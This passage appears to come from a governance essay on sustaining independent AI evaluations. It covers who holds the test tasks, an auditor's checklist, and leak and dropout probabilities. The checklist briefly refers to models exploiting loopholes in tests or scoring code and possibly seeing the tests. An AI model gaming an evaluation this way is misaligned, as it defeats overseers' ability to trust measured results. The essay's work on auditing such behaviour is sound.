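The arrangement with MLCommons could be the most durable, because members' fees would keep funding it. The companies under test should have no vote on the tasks, the judge or the timing of publication. Otherwise, they could weaken the test through a series of changes that each looked reasonable.

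In all four arrangements, the auditor needs a fixed list of things to check. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests that a defensible report should state what counts as one result, whether the model could see the tests or the scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the judges decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued once the loophole was closed. The auditor should also judge a random sample of runs without knowing which model produced them.

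Splitting the work raises the risk of a leak, because every organisation that holds a copy of the tasks can leak them. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of a leak per year. Over five years, one organisation would have about a 10% chance of leaking the tasks, and three organisations together would have about a 26% chance. Letting the auditor read the tasks only on the holder's premises avoids a third copy.

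The series also becomes easier to interrupt. If each organisation has a 90% chance of still taking part after five years, the chance that all three are is only 73%. The agreement should therefore name a successor for each role and require each holder to deposit an encrypted copy of the tasks, software and transcripts in a separate archive. The successor would still need the developers' consent to test old closed models, so any promise of access should name the series and pass to whoever runs it next.
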